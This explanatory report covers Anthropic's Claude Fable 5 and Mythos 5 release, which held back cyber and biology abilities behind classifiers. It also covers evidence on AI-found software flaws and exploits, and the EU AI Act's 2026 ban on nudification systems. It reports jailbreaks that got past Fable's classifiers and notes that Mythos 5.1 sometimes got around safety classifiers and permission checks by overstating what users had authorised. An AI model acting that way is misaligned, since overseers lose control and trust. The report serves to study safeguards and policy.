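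Forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future version of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The estimated uplift for mid-2025 models was much smaller, at 1.42-fold, with a range reaching 2.62.

The Active Site and Los Alamos trials are reassuring only about beginners using models that are now more than a year old. They did not test newer models or trained biologists, who already have the manual skill and can recognise bad advice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers, who could employ such biologists.

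## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable: one model with cyber and biology abilities held back

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same model to selected organisations as Claude Mythos 5 and to everyone else as Claude Fable 5. Fable has classifiers that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards for Mythos. Both versions have the same dangerous abilities, and only the software around Fable keeps the public from using them.

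### Who gets which version

Anthropic had announced a first version, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. It was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make a computer do something its owner didn't intend. Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. The company explains in *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* that it wanted safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse before it offered such abilities to everyone. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, says the company released Fable in June because it was growing more confident in those safeguards.

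Mythos users don't all get the same abilities. Security teams get the model without the cyber safeguards, while biology laboratories get it without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. By version 5.2, released in November, organisations could apply through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme also covers Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the company now holds back some abilities in its cheaper models too.

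Claude Security is a partial exception. It runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to every customer with an Enterprise plan. It scans the customer's code for flaws and suggests fixes, which a person then reviews. These customers benefit from Mythos's ability to find flaws but have no direct access to the model.

### What happens to a request

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5.1 to look for security flaws in an app. According to Anthropic's system card for that version, a probe first checks the model's internal activity for signs that the conversation is about cybersecurity. The probe passes anything it flags to a classifier, a separate language model trained on examples of harmful exchanges. Both results determine whether the system blocks the request. If it does, most of Anthropic's apps send the request to Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user about the switch. According to Anthropic's *Introducing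 Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, developers who build Fable into their own software have to set up this fallback themselves and plan for refusals.

The programmer, or anyone else, can have Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, but the safeguards block searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable form that companies ship to customers. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their software's source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. This distinction does little to protect open-source software, because anyone can read its source code, but the classifiers still block requests to turn a flaw into an exploit.

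The classifiers also screen for distillation, in which a rival asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. By version 5.2, flagged cyber questions still went to Opus 4.8, but flagged biology questions went to the newer Opus 5.

In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like its fallback model, Opus 4.8. Before the June launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in a short test. paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a software blog, that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of version 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Those attackers got past the safeguards but only reached the abilities of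 Opus 4.8.

While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model itself had worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored outputs. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and it sometimes got around these controls by overstating what the user had authorised.

### False alarms

Anthropic reported in June that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) points out that this figure includes requests the classifiers were right to stop, so it is not a false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate may be close to this figure, though, because few users are attackers. If one session in a thousand were malicious and 5% led to a fallback, at least 98% of the fallbacks would be false alarms.

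Individual users' fallback rates can also differ widely from the average. A novelist might never see a fallback, but a biologist could see them throughout the day, because most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 at first triggered one. Anthropic later changed the biology safeguards and reported substantially fewer false alarms.

Anthropic causes many of the false alarms deliberately. It sets the classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the limit still gets nothing dangerous. The company calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Willison (2026) observed on launch day, in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, that the safeguards triggered often enough that Anthropic had built new ways for software to detect and handle the blocks.

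The safeguards also reduce Fable's scores on tests unrelated to hacking. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands. According to paddo, Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards. In July, some users insisted that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. Within a day, outside testers found that the model was unchanged and a classifier was routing its hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

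The gap is smaller in version 5.2, where Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a related test of scientific work. The two tests contain different tasks, so these scores don't prove that the classifiers improved. But Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 had significantly fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though more than Opus 5.

### The June shutdown

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. As background, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and in one case to write code that demonstrated an exploit.

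Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model tested could produce the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. By Anthropic's account, getting past the safeguards gave almost no extra capability, because the blocked request fell within the safety margin. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but comparing the results with those of weaker models was the right test.

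The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, that method had exposed nothing new. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

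### What AISLE showed the small models

The security company AISLE had made a similar argument about Mythos Preview in April. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, reported that small, cheap models could recognise flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. AISLE sells a system for finding such flaws, and Fort mainly argues that the system around a model matters more than the model.

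The best-known flaw was 17 years old and gave an attacker complete control of some computers running the FreeBSD operating system. The software copied data from the network into a space in memory without checking that the data would fit. AISLE gave eight models the faulty function, told them that it handled network data whose length the sender set, and asked them to assess its security. The models had no tools and a single attempt. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

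A 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system was much harder to recognise. It depends on very large numbers wrapping around to small ones, as a car's mileage counter does when it runs out of digits. One of the eight models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, explained the whole problem, but another, Qwen3 32B, classified the code as safe. Fort acknowledges that AISLE's prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider wraparound.

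After Fort published these results, Chase Brower, a reader, gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran the original and repaired versions three times each through several models. The table shows the six models with complete results, along with AISLE's grades for the OpenBSD test:

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw (of 3) | Called the repaired code safe (of 3) | OpenBSD grade |
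|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 | 1 | D |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 3 | 0 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 | 0 | B− |

These models found the real flaw in all 18 runs on the original code but raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs on repaired code. A program that called every function dangerous would also have found the flaw 18 times. Three of the six models never recognised the repair, so their success on the original code is little evidence that they can tell flawed code from safe code.

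The rankings also change from one test to another. AISLE had earlier tested over 25 models on a short piece of code that looks vulnerable but discards the attacker's input before using it. GPT-OSS-20b correctly classified the code as safe, while GPT-OSS-120b and many larger models did not. AISLE first ran that test in May 2025, and Anthropic's newer models have since passed it.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

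Someone searching a large program for flaws doesn't know which function to examine. A commenter on the LessWrong forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's method to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* makes the same objection and adds that many sceptics, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, had cited AISLE's results.

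False alarms matter far more in a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain a flaw. A model that finds all 10 but also flags two thirds of the safe functions would raise 6,660 false alarms. The rate should be lower for ordinary code, which looks less like flawed code than a repaired function does. But even at a rate of 1%, someone would have to check about 100 false alarms along with the 10 real flaws.

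Fort agrees that the tests didn't cover the search through a whole program, but he argues that a good harness narrows the search before the model looks closely, as AISLE's system and Anthropic's do. He says Anthropic's harness ranks files by how exposed they are to attack, lets the model form and test theories, and uses a tool that detects when a program misuses memory. Such a tool can remove many false alarms, because a claimed memory flaw is much more likely to be real if the model can trigger it.

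Fort told the essay's author that critics had confused AISLE's small experiments with its real discoveries. AISLE had been searching live software since mid-2025 and had found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, including 15 in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. AISLE later used public records to argue that its system matched Mythos. It also cited a ranking by the University of California, Berkeley, that put it first in three of eight categories.

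This record is much better evidence than the isolated functions, because AISLE had to find the flaws itself. But it reflects the work of an expert company's whole system, which has used many models, some of them Anthropic's, so it doesn't show that a small model could replace Mythos in the same system. Public records also leave out flaws that either company has found but not yet disclosed.

Anthropic's tests allow a closer comparison between models. In one, models received about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects, with no clues about where a flaw might be. In another, models tried to turn crashes that an earlier model had found in the Firefox browser into exploits. Opus 5 is available to the public, although some cyber requests sent to it also fall back to Opus 4.8.

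| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs: found a flaw (% of trials) | 78.7 | 80.0 | 79.4 |
| Open-source programs: took control of the program (number of trials) | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Firefox: wrote a full exploit (% of 250 trials) | 98.0 | 88.4 | 52.4 |

Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos, which supports Fort's view that finding them doesn't require a restricted model. This result doesn't show that a model with 3.6 billion parameters could do the same. Mythos was much better than Opus 5 at turning flaws into attacks. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, so Mythos's 98% success rate doesn't mean it could break into an ordinary user's browser that often.

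AISLE's results suggest a similar division. Mythos found an inventive way around a limit on how much data it could send at once when attacking FreeBSD. None of the small models found the same solution. Several proposed others that looked plausible, but nobody tested them. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* discusses AISLE's report and a second one, and notes that both leave open whether Mythos is still better at building usable exploits.

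The results for Opus 5 also show how hard it is to keep this ability out of a model through training. Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article. The model still turned more than half of the Firefox crashes into working exploits. Exploits are programs, so a model that is very good at programming can probably learn much of what it needs from ordinary code, which makes hacking more like the deadline stories than like a rare finding about a virus.

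### How much a harness can change

The same model can score very differently in two harnesses. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar environments, in a harness adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% in the standard one. Someone who had seen only the standard result would have underestimated the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

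Simple changes to the harness can also improve a model's results. ExploitBench tests how far models can get towards an exploit for known flaws in the Chrome browser. Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.8 out of 16 stages, and 12.6 when the harness prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped early.

Improving a harness doesn't always raise the score. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models improve their own harnesses for fixing ordinary programming errors in eight languages. For each language, the model studied failed attempts at 20 tasks, then edited its instructions, memory and tools. The researchers tested each harness on 50 new tasks. The improved harness beat a minimal one in most of the 24 combinations of model and language, but it made almost no difference for Python with any model, or for GPT-5-mini in any language.

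Yang and colleagues explain this pattern by the mistakes the harnesses corrected. A model might find the right repair but submit code that doesn't compile, which a harness can prevent by making the model check first. Such failures made up 70% of the detected process errors in C++ but under 10% in Go. GPT-5-mini made few such mistakes, so its harness had little to correct. The researchers conclude that a harness helps a model use the skill it has but doesn't raise the limit of that skill.

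Harnesses also don't transfer perfectly. When Yang and colleagues moved a harness unchanged to another programming language, it helped in 18 of 20 cases, but in 14 of them it did worse than one developed for that language. A published harness for finding flaws in one kind of software might therefore still need expert work before it performs well on another.

Stronger models sometimes need less support. Earlier Claude models struggled to play Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools, whereas Fable 5 finished the game with a minimal harness that showed it only the screen. But stronger models can also gain more from the same support. In another game, Slay the Spire, having a file for notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. So a good harness may narrow the gap between a public model and Mythos on one task and widen it on another.

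Together, these results make it likely that an expert with a good harness and a public model can do much of the flaw-finding that Anthropic first reserved for its partners. The evidence that this combination can match Mythos at writing exploits is much weaker. To settle this, researchers would need to give Mythos and several public models the same harness, budget and large programs, then count confirmed flaws, false alarms and working exploits.

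### The case for staged access

Giving defenders access first lets them fix some flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. Fixes take time because developers have to write them and users have to install them. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company committed up to $100 million in free use for Glasswing partners and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, about 200 organisations had access before the June launch.

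Staged access also gives Anthropic a record of who is using the model. Glasswing partners have to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and the company began storing all requests to Fable and Mythos for 30 days, even those from business customers. These records can help it detect attacks split into harmless-looking requests. However, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without any stored records until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors requests kept on the customer's own servers.

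In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz defends even safeguards that often misfire. He writes that "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos", because Anthropic would otherwise have left the public with Opus. On this view, someone who gets Opus's answers to 5% of their questions and Fable's to the rest is better off than someone who gets only Opus's. The argument works for most people, but less well for a biologist whose questions nearly all fall in the blocked area.

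### The objections

False alarms can hold up useful research. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and nine of the 14 proteins they worked on yielded strong candidates. Meanwhile, Fable was sending most biology questions from the public to Opus 4.8. Verification helps researchers at established organisations, but independent researchers may find it harder to qualify.

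Access is also unequal among defenders. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, by the consultancy Forrester, warns that Mythos widens the gap between well-funded security teams and the rest because it requires both approval and a large budget. Anthropic has reduced this problem by letting everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. In June it was also extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including maintainers of open-source software, according to Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026).

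Defenders who rely on Mythos can lose access to it suddenly. The June export controls cut off everyone, including Glasswing partners, and only some US organisations had regained access by the end of that month. An open-weight model is less capable, but a hospital can run a copy on its own machines, where nobody else can switch it off.

Any head start is also short. In November, Anthropic compared its models on a test of rediscovering known flaws. Mythos 5.1, released in September, scored 78.3%, while the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. Opus 5.5 also beat Mythos 5.1 on a test of cyberattack scenarios and one of protein design. Mythos 5.2 beat both on all three tests, so Anthropic's most capable model still led, but a cheaper model had passed the previous Mythos within about two months of its release.

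The gap may be larger in open-ended biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a trial in which expert teams worked on difficult scenarios with Anthropic's models. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without AI, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. None of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so graders didn't think any of the plans were likely to work, even with the extra help.

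Anthropic has added classifiers to its own cheaper models as they improved, but it can't add them to its rivals' models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on the company's own version of the cyberattack test, about the same as Mythos 5.1, though the two companies used different tasks. OpenAI can also choose who uses its model. But if an open-weight model reaches the same level, anyone will be able to run it without a classifier, and defenders will have only the fixes they have made by then.

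## European Union rules for models, systems and sexualised images

In the cases so far, companies chose which abilities to withhold. Since December 2, 2026, the European Union has required them to withhold the ability to make realistic nude or sexual pictures of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission announced the change in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Some of the Act's rules apply to models, some to systems and some to outputs, which determines who is responsible when an ability returns by another route.

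### How the Act separates models from systems

The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the Act's definitions. An AI system is "a machine-based system" that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as content, predictions or decisions. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can do many distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different systems.

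The boundary between a model and a system depends on a recital, an explanatory note that helps courts interpret an EU law. The recital treats a user interface as part of a system. The European Commission therefore regards an AI agent as a system, because an agent usually combines a model with some kind of interface.

The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even for free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, but the term excludes people who use one for personal, non-professional purposes.

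Lawmakers expected companies to combine AI products. A company that builds a model into its own system is a "downstream provider", whether it made the model itself or gets it from another company under contract. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes misuse that results from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems".

| Rule | Applies to | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data | General-purpose model | The model's provider |
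| Risk assessment and safety tests | General-purpose model with systemic risk | The model's provider |
| Ban on sexualised images without consent | System | The system's provider, and deployers who use it for this purpose |
| Machine-readable marks | Output | The system's provider |
| Deepfake labels | Output | The deployer |

### Which models count

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler criterion. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate written or spoken language, or turn text into images or video.

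A common estimate of training compute is:

Compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports two worked examples from the guidelines. The first model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, or three quarters of the threshold. The second has 1 billion parameters but used 6.5 × 10^23 operations, more than six times the threshold, so a small model can exceed the threshold if it is trained for long enough.

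Leaving one modality out of a model often doesn't change its status. Claude has no image output but counts because it generates language, and an image generator counts even if it cannot hold a conversation. Evo 2 generates DNA, so it doesn't meet the modality part of the criterion, however much compute its training took. The criterion therefore doesn't cover a kind of model whose developers worried about dangerous viruses.

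According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model below the threshold can still count if it is general enough, and one above it may not count if it lacks generality. The guidelines explain how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

Under the guidelines, someone who changes another provider's model becomes a provider of a general-purpose model only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Restoring a filtered ability can take far less. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 550 billion tokens, then retrained them on 305 million, which took about 0.06% as much compute. Their models were too small to meet the guidelines' criterion for general-purpose models, but the proportion suggests that someone could undo a filter in a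 larger model without taking on any of a model provider's duties.

### Tools and other models in the Code of Practice

The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes once training exceeds 10^25 operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below that level. Connecting a model to a search engine or a better harness can make the whole system more capable, but it adds no training compute, so it doesn't move the model over the threshold.

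The safety tests are supposed to take that system into account. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, developers of models with systemic risk have to consider access to tools, including other AI models, as a possible source of risk, and consider how the model interacts with other AI systems. Their tests should give the model a harness and tools similar to those it will have in use, and match the skill of realistic attackers.

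By that standard, a developer could not test a model's hacking ability with single prompts if customers will run it in a loop with a debugger. A developer can prepare for the tools it expects, but not for every open-weight model that a user might pair with its own. It could start with tests like those by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, who combined models from different developers.

The Code has "limited legal effect", in the words of a 2026 amendment to the Act. Providers may rely on the Code to show that they comply, but following it creates no legal presumption that they do.

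### Marks and labels on outputs

The rules on outputs apply no matter how a system made the content. Since August 2, 2026, deployers have had to label deepfakes, and providers have had to put machine-readable marks on generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to mark content.

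The marking rule covers text as well as images, audio and video, so a company can't avoid it by having its model write a picture as code. The Act doesn't specify whether the mark belongs in the code or in the rendered picture. A mark in an SVG file might be a single line that anyone can delete. Providers must make their marks robust only as far as is technically feasible, so how much protection an SVG needs is open to interpretation.

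The deepfake rule could cover even Fable's painting of a parking garage. According to Mayer Brown's law firm summary, *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's guidelines extend the term "deepfake" to realistic scenes that "could exist", even if they never did. Context also matters, because a newspaper reader might mistake the painting for a photograph, but nobody would in a gallery of AI paintings.

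Labelling a fake nude as fake does little to help the woman it depicts if her colleagues are passing it round. Removing the picture helps more, and the United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours. The EU has no such deadline, but its new ban applies to the systems that make the pictures.

### The Grok images

In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of others, often women and minors, without their consent. According to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), an update to Grok's image-editing tools had created a loophole. A change to a product's features can therefore allow a forbidden use that a safety test done before the change would not have caught.

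Werner (2026) reported in *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* that X had announced changes to reduce the spread of such images, and that by January 22 the Commission was considering a ban on the tools. Despite the changes, Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women as lawmakers moved towards a ban, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*.

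Grok also has its own app and website, and a restriction on X does not automatically apply there. The Tech Policy Press finding shows that the function was still available somewhere, but does not by itself establish whether X's restrictions had left it open on the app or website. A regulator would have to test each with the same requests.

The scandal gave the ban broad support. The European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that members voted 569 to 45 for a negotiating position that included the ban. Parliament and the member states reached a deal on May 7. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) linked the deal directly to the outrage over Grok.

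### What the ban covers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A second provision bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent, with exceptions for lawful work such as police investigations and safety testing.

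A provider breaks the ban if it intends the system to make such material, as with an app that advertises undressing people in photographs. A provider without that intent also breaks the ban if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This second condition can apply to a general image tool.

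Providers may choose their safeguards. The recitals suggest cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, limits on use, and ways of detecting abuse. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and either prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The recitals also say that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability. A provider may therefore keep an image model that could produce such pictures, as long as the product it sells reliably prevents them.

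Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An advertising agency that uses an image tool with weak safeguards to make shoe advertisements does not break the ban, even if the tool accidentally produces a nude.

The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, pictures of people nobody could identify, or edits that do not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown, such as brightening an existing picture. The setting need not be realistic, so a believable nude of a real politician having lunch in space would still be covered.

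A model cannot detect whether the person in a sexual image consented, so the ban deals with consent outside the model. If a provider intends its system to make intimate images, its safeguards should include a reliable way to obtain and prove the consent of the people depicted.

### A model that draws in code

If someone asks Claude for a nude drawing of a real person and Claude makes a cartoonish SVG, the rules almost certainly don't cover it, because the recitals exclude such images and courts give weight to recitals. It is less clear whether the rules cover a photorealistic painting made by a Python program.

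If a chat app runs the program and displays the picture, the system as a whole has generated an image, even though the model wrote only text. It would be odd if the provider could escape the ban by leaving the drawing to a renderer. This is an interpretation, because the ban does not mention code, and it is less certain when a developer receives only the program and runs it elsewhere. The developer's app may then be the system that generates the image, unless the program itself counts as "similar material".

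Anthropic's employees needed a painting engine and repeated feedback for their best pictures, and none of the published examples shows a recognisable person. It is therefore unclear whether a realistic nude of a real person is a "reproducible outcome" of Claude's drawing ability. The text also doesn't settle whether adding a painting engine is a "significant technical modification". The engine leaves the model itself unchanged, which is a reason to think it isn't one.

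### An assistant that calls another company's generator

Under the text, a company that sells an assistant under its own name is the assistant's provider, even if the assistant sends picture requests to another company's image model. If customers could foreseeably use the assistant to undress people in images, it needs adequate safeguards.

The Act requires the system to have safeguards but does not specify which company must build them, so it seems the assistant's provider may rely on the generator's filters if they work. The provider would be unwise to assume they do, because image generators refused very few requests for other kinds of harmful pictures in tests by Zhu and colleagues.

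The generator's developer is clearly responsible for an image app it sells to the public. If the developer only lets other companies' software send requests to the generator, it may be supplying a model rather than a system. The ban applies to systems, so on that reading only the assistant's provider would be liable. But a court could decide that this connection is enough of an interface to make the generator a system.

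Splitting the work between companies may also change who supervises it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, alone supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. The text does not settle who supervises an assistant that combines its own company's language model with another company's image model.

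### A user who joins two products

In the image experiment by Jones and colleagues, DALL-E 3 generated an ordinary picture of a clothed adult and Stable Diffusion turned it into a nude. Suppose a user does the same with a picture of a real person, and neither product was made for this.

Whether the ban applies depends first on who the user is. A photographer who does this for a business is a deployer, and the ban applies because the recitals expressly include misuse of lawful systems not intended for such pictures. Someone who does it at home for personal reasons is not a deployer, so this ban does not apply, though criminal and privacy law may. If either offers the combination to others as an undressing tool, even for free, that person becomes a provider and breaks the ban.

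The first product's provider has probably done nothing forbidden, because its system produced only a clothed figure. The Act refers to foreseeable misuse, which arguably includes interaction with other AI systems, to judge a system's safeguards against generating forbidden material, and this system generated none. On this reading, the ban leaves open the gap that the experiment exposed, at least for the company whose model did the difficult part.

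The second product's provider is more exposed to the ban, because its system made the nude. But if the product is an open-weight model without an interface, it may not count as a system. The recitals mention open-source releases and make allowance for their developers having fewer ways to correct misuse, so lawmakers evidently expected the ban to cover some of them. A user may also have removed the safeguards first. The text does not specify whether a short retraining run, which can be enough to undo refusals, is a "significant technical modification".

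### Enforcement

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky explains that large companies face the higher of the two figures and small companies face the lower. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000. This is a weak deterrent for a profitable site, although authorities can also order a system off the market.

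Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) report in *Targeted and Ignored* that many of these sites are small and based outside the EU. In an audit published before the ban applied, they searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that the sites depicted 50 members in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were online at the time. The 50 also include members who appeared only in search results for pages that no longer existed or may never have held an image.

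Of the 50 members, 22 appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudification app beside a person's biography or portrait. These sites don't generate anything themselves. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover them and the misuse of open-weight models. They also want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to have their own duties.

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps (the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). It made these requests under a separate law, the Digital Services Act.

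A day later, *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban, but those nine sites had not shut down or blocked European visitors in advance. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until January 8, 2027. The final version could answer some of the open questions about code, shared generators and open-weight models, but only the courts can settle them.
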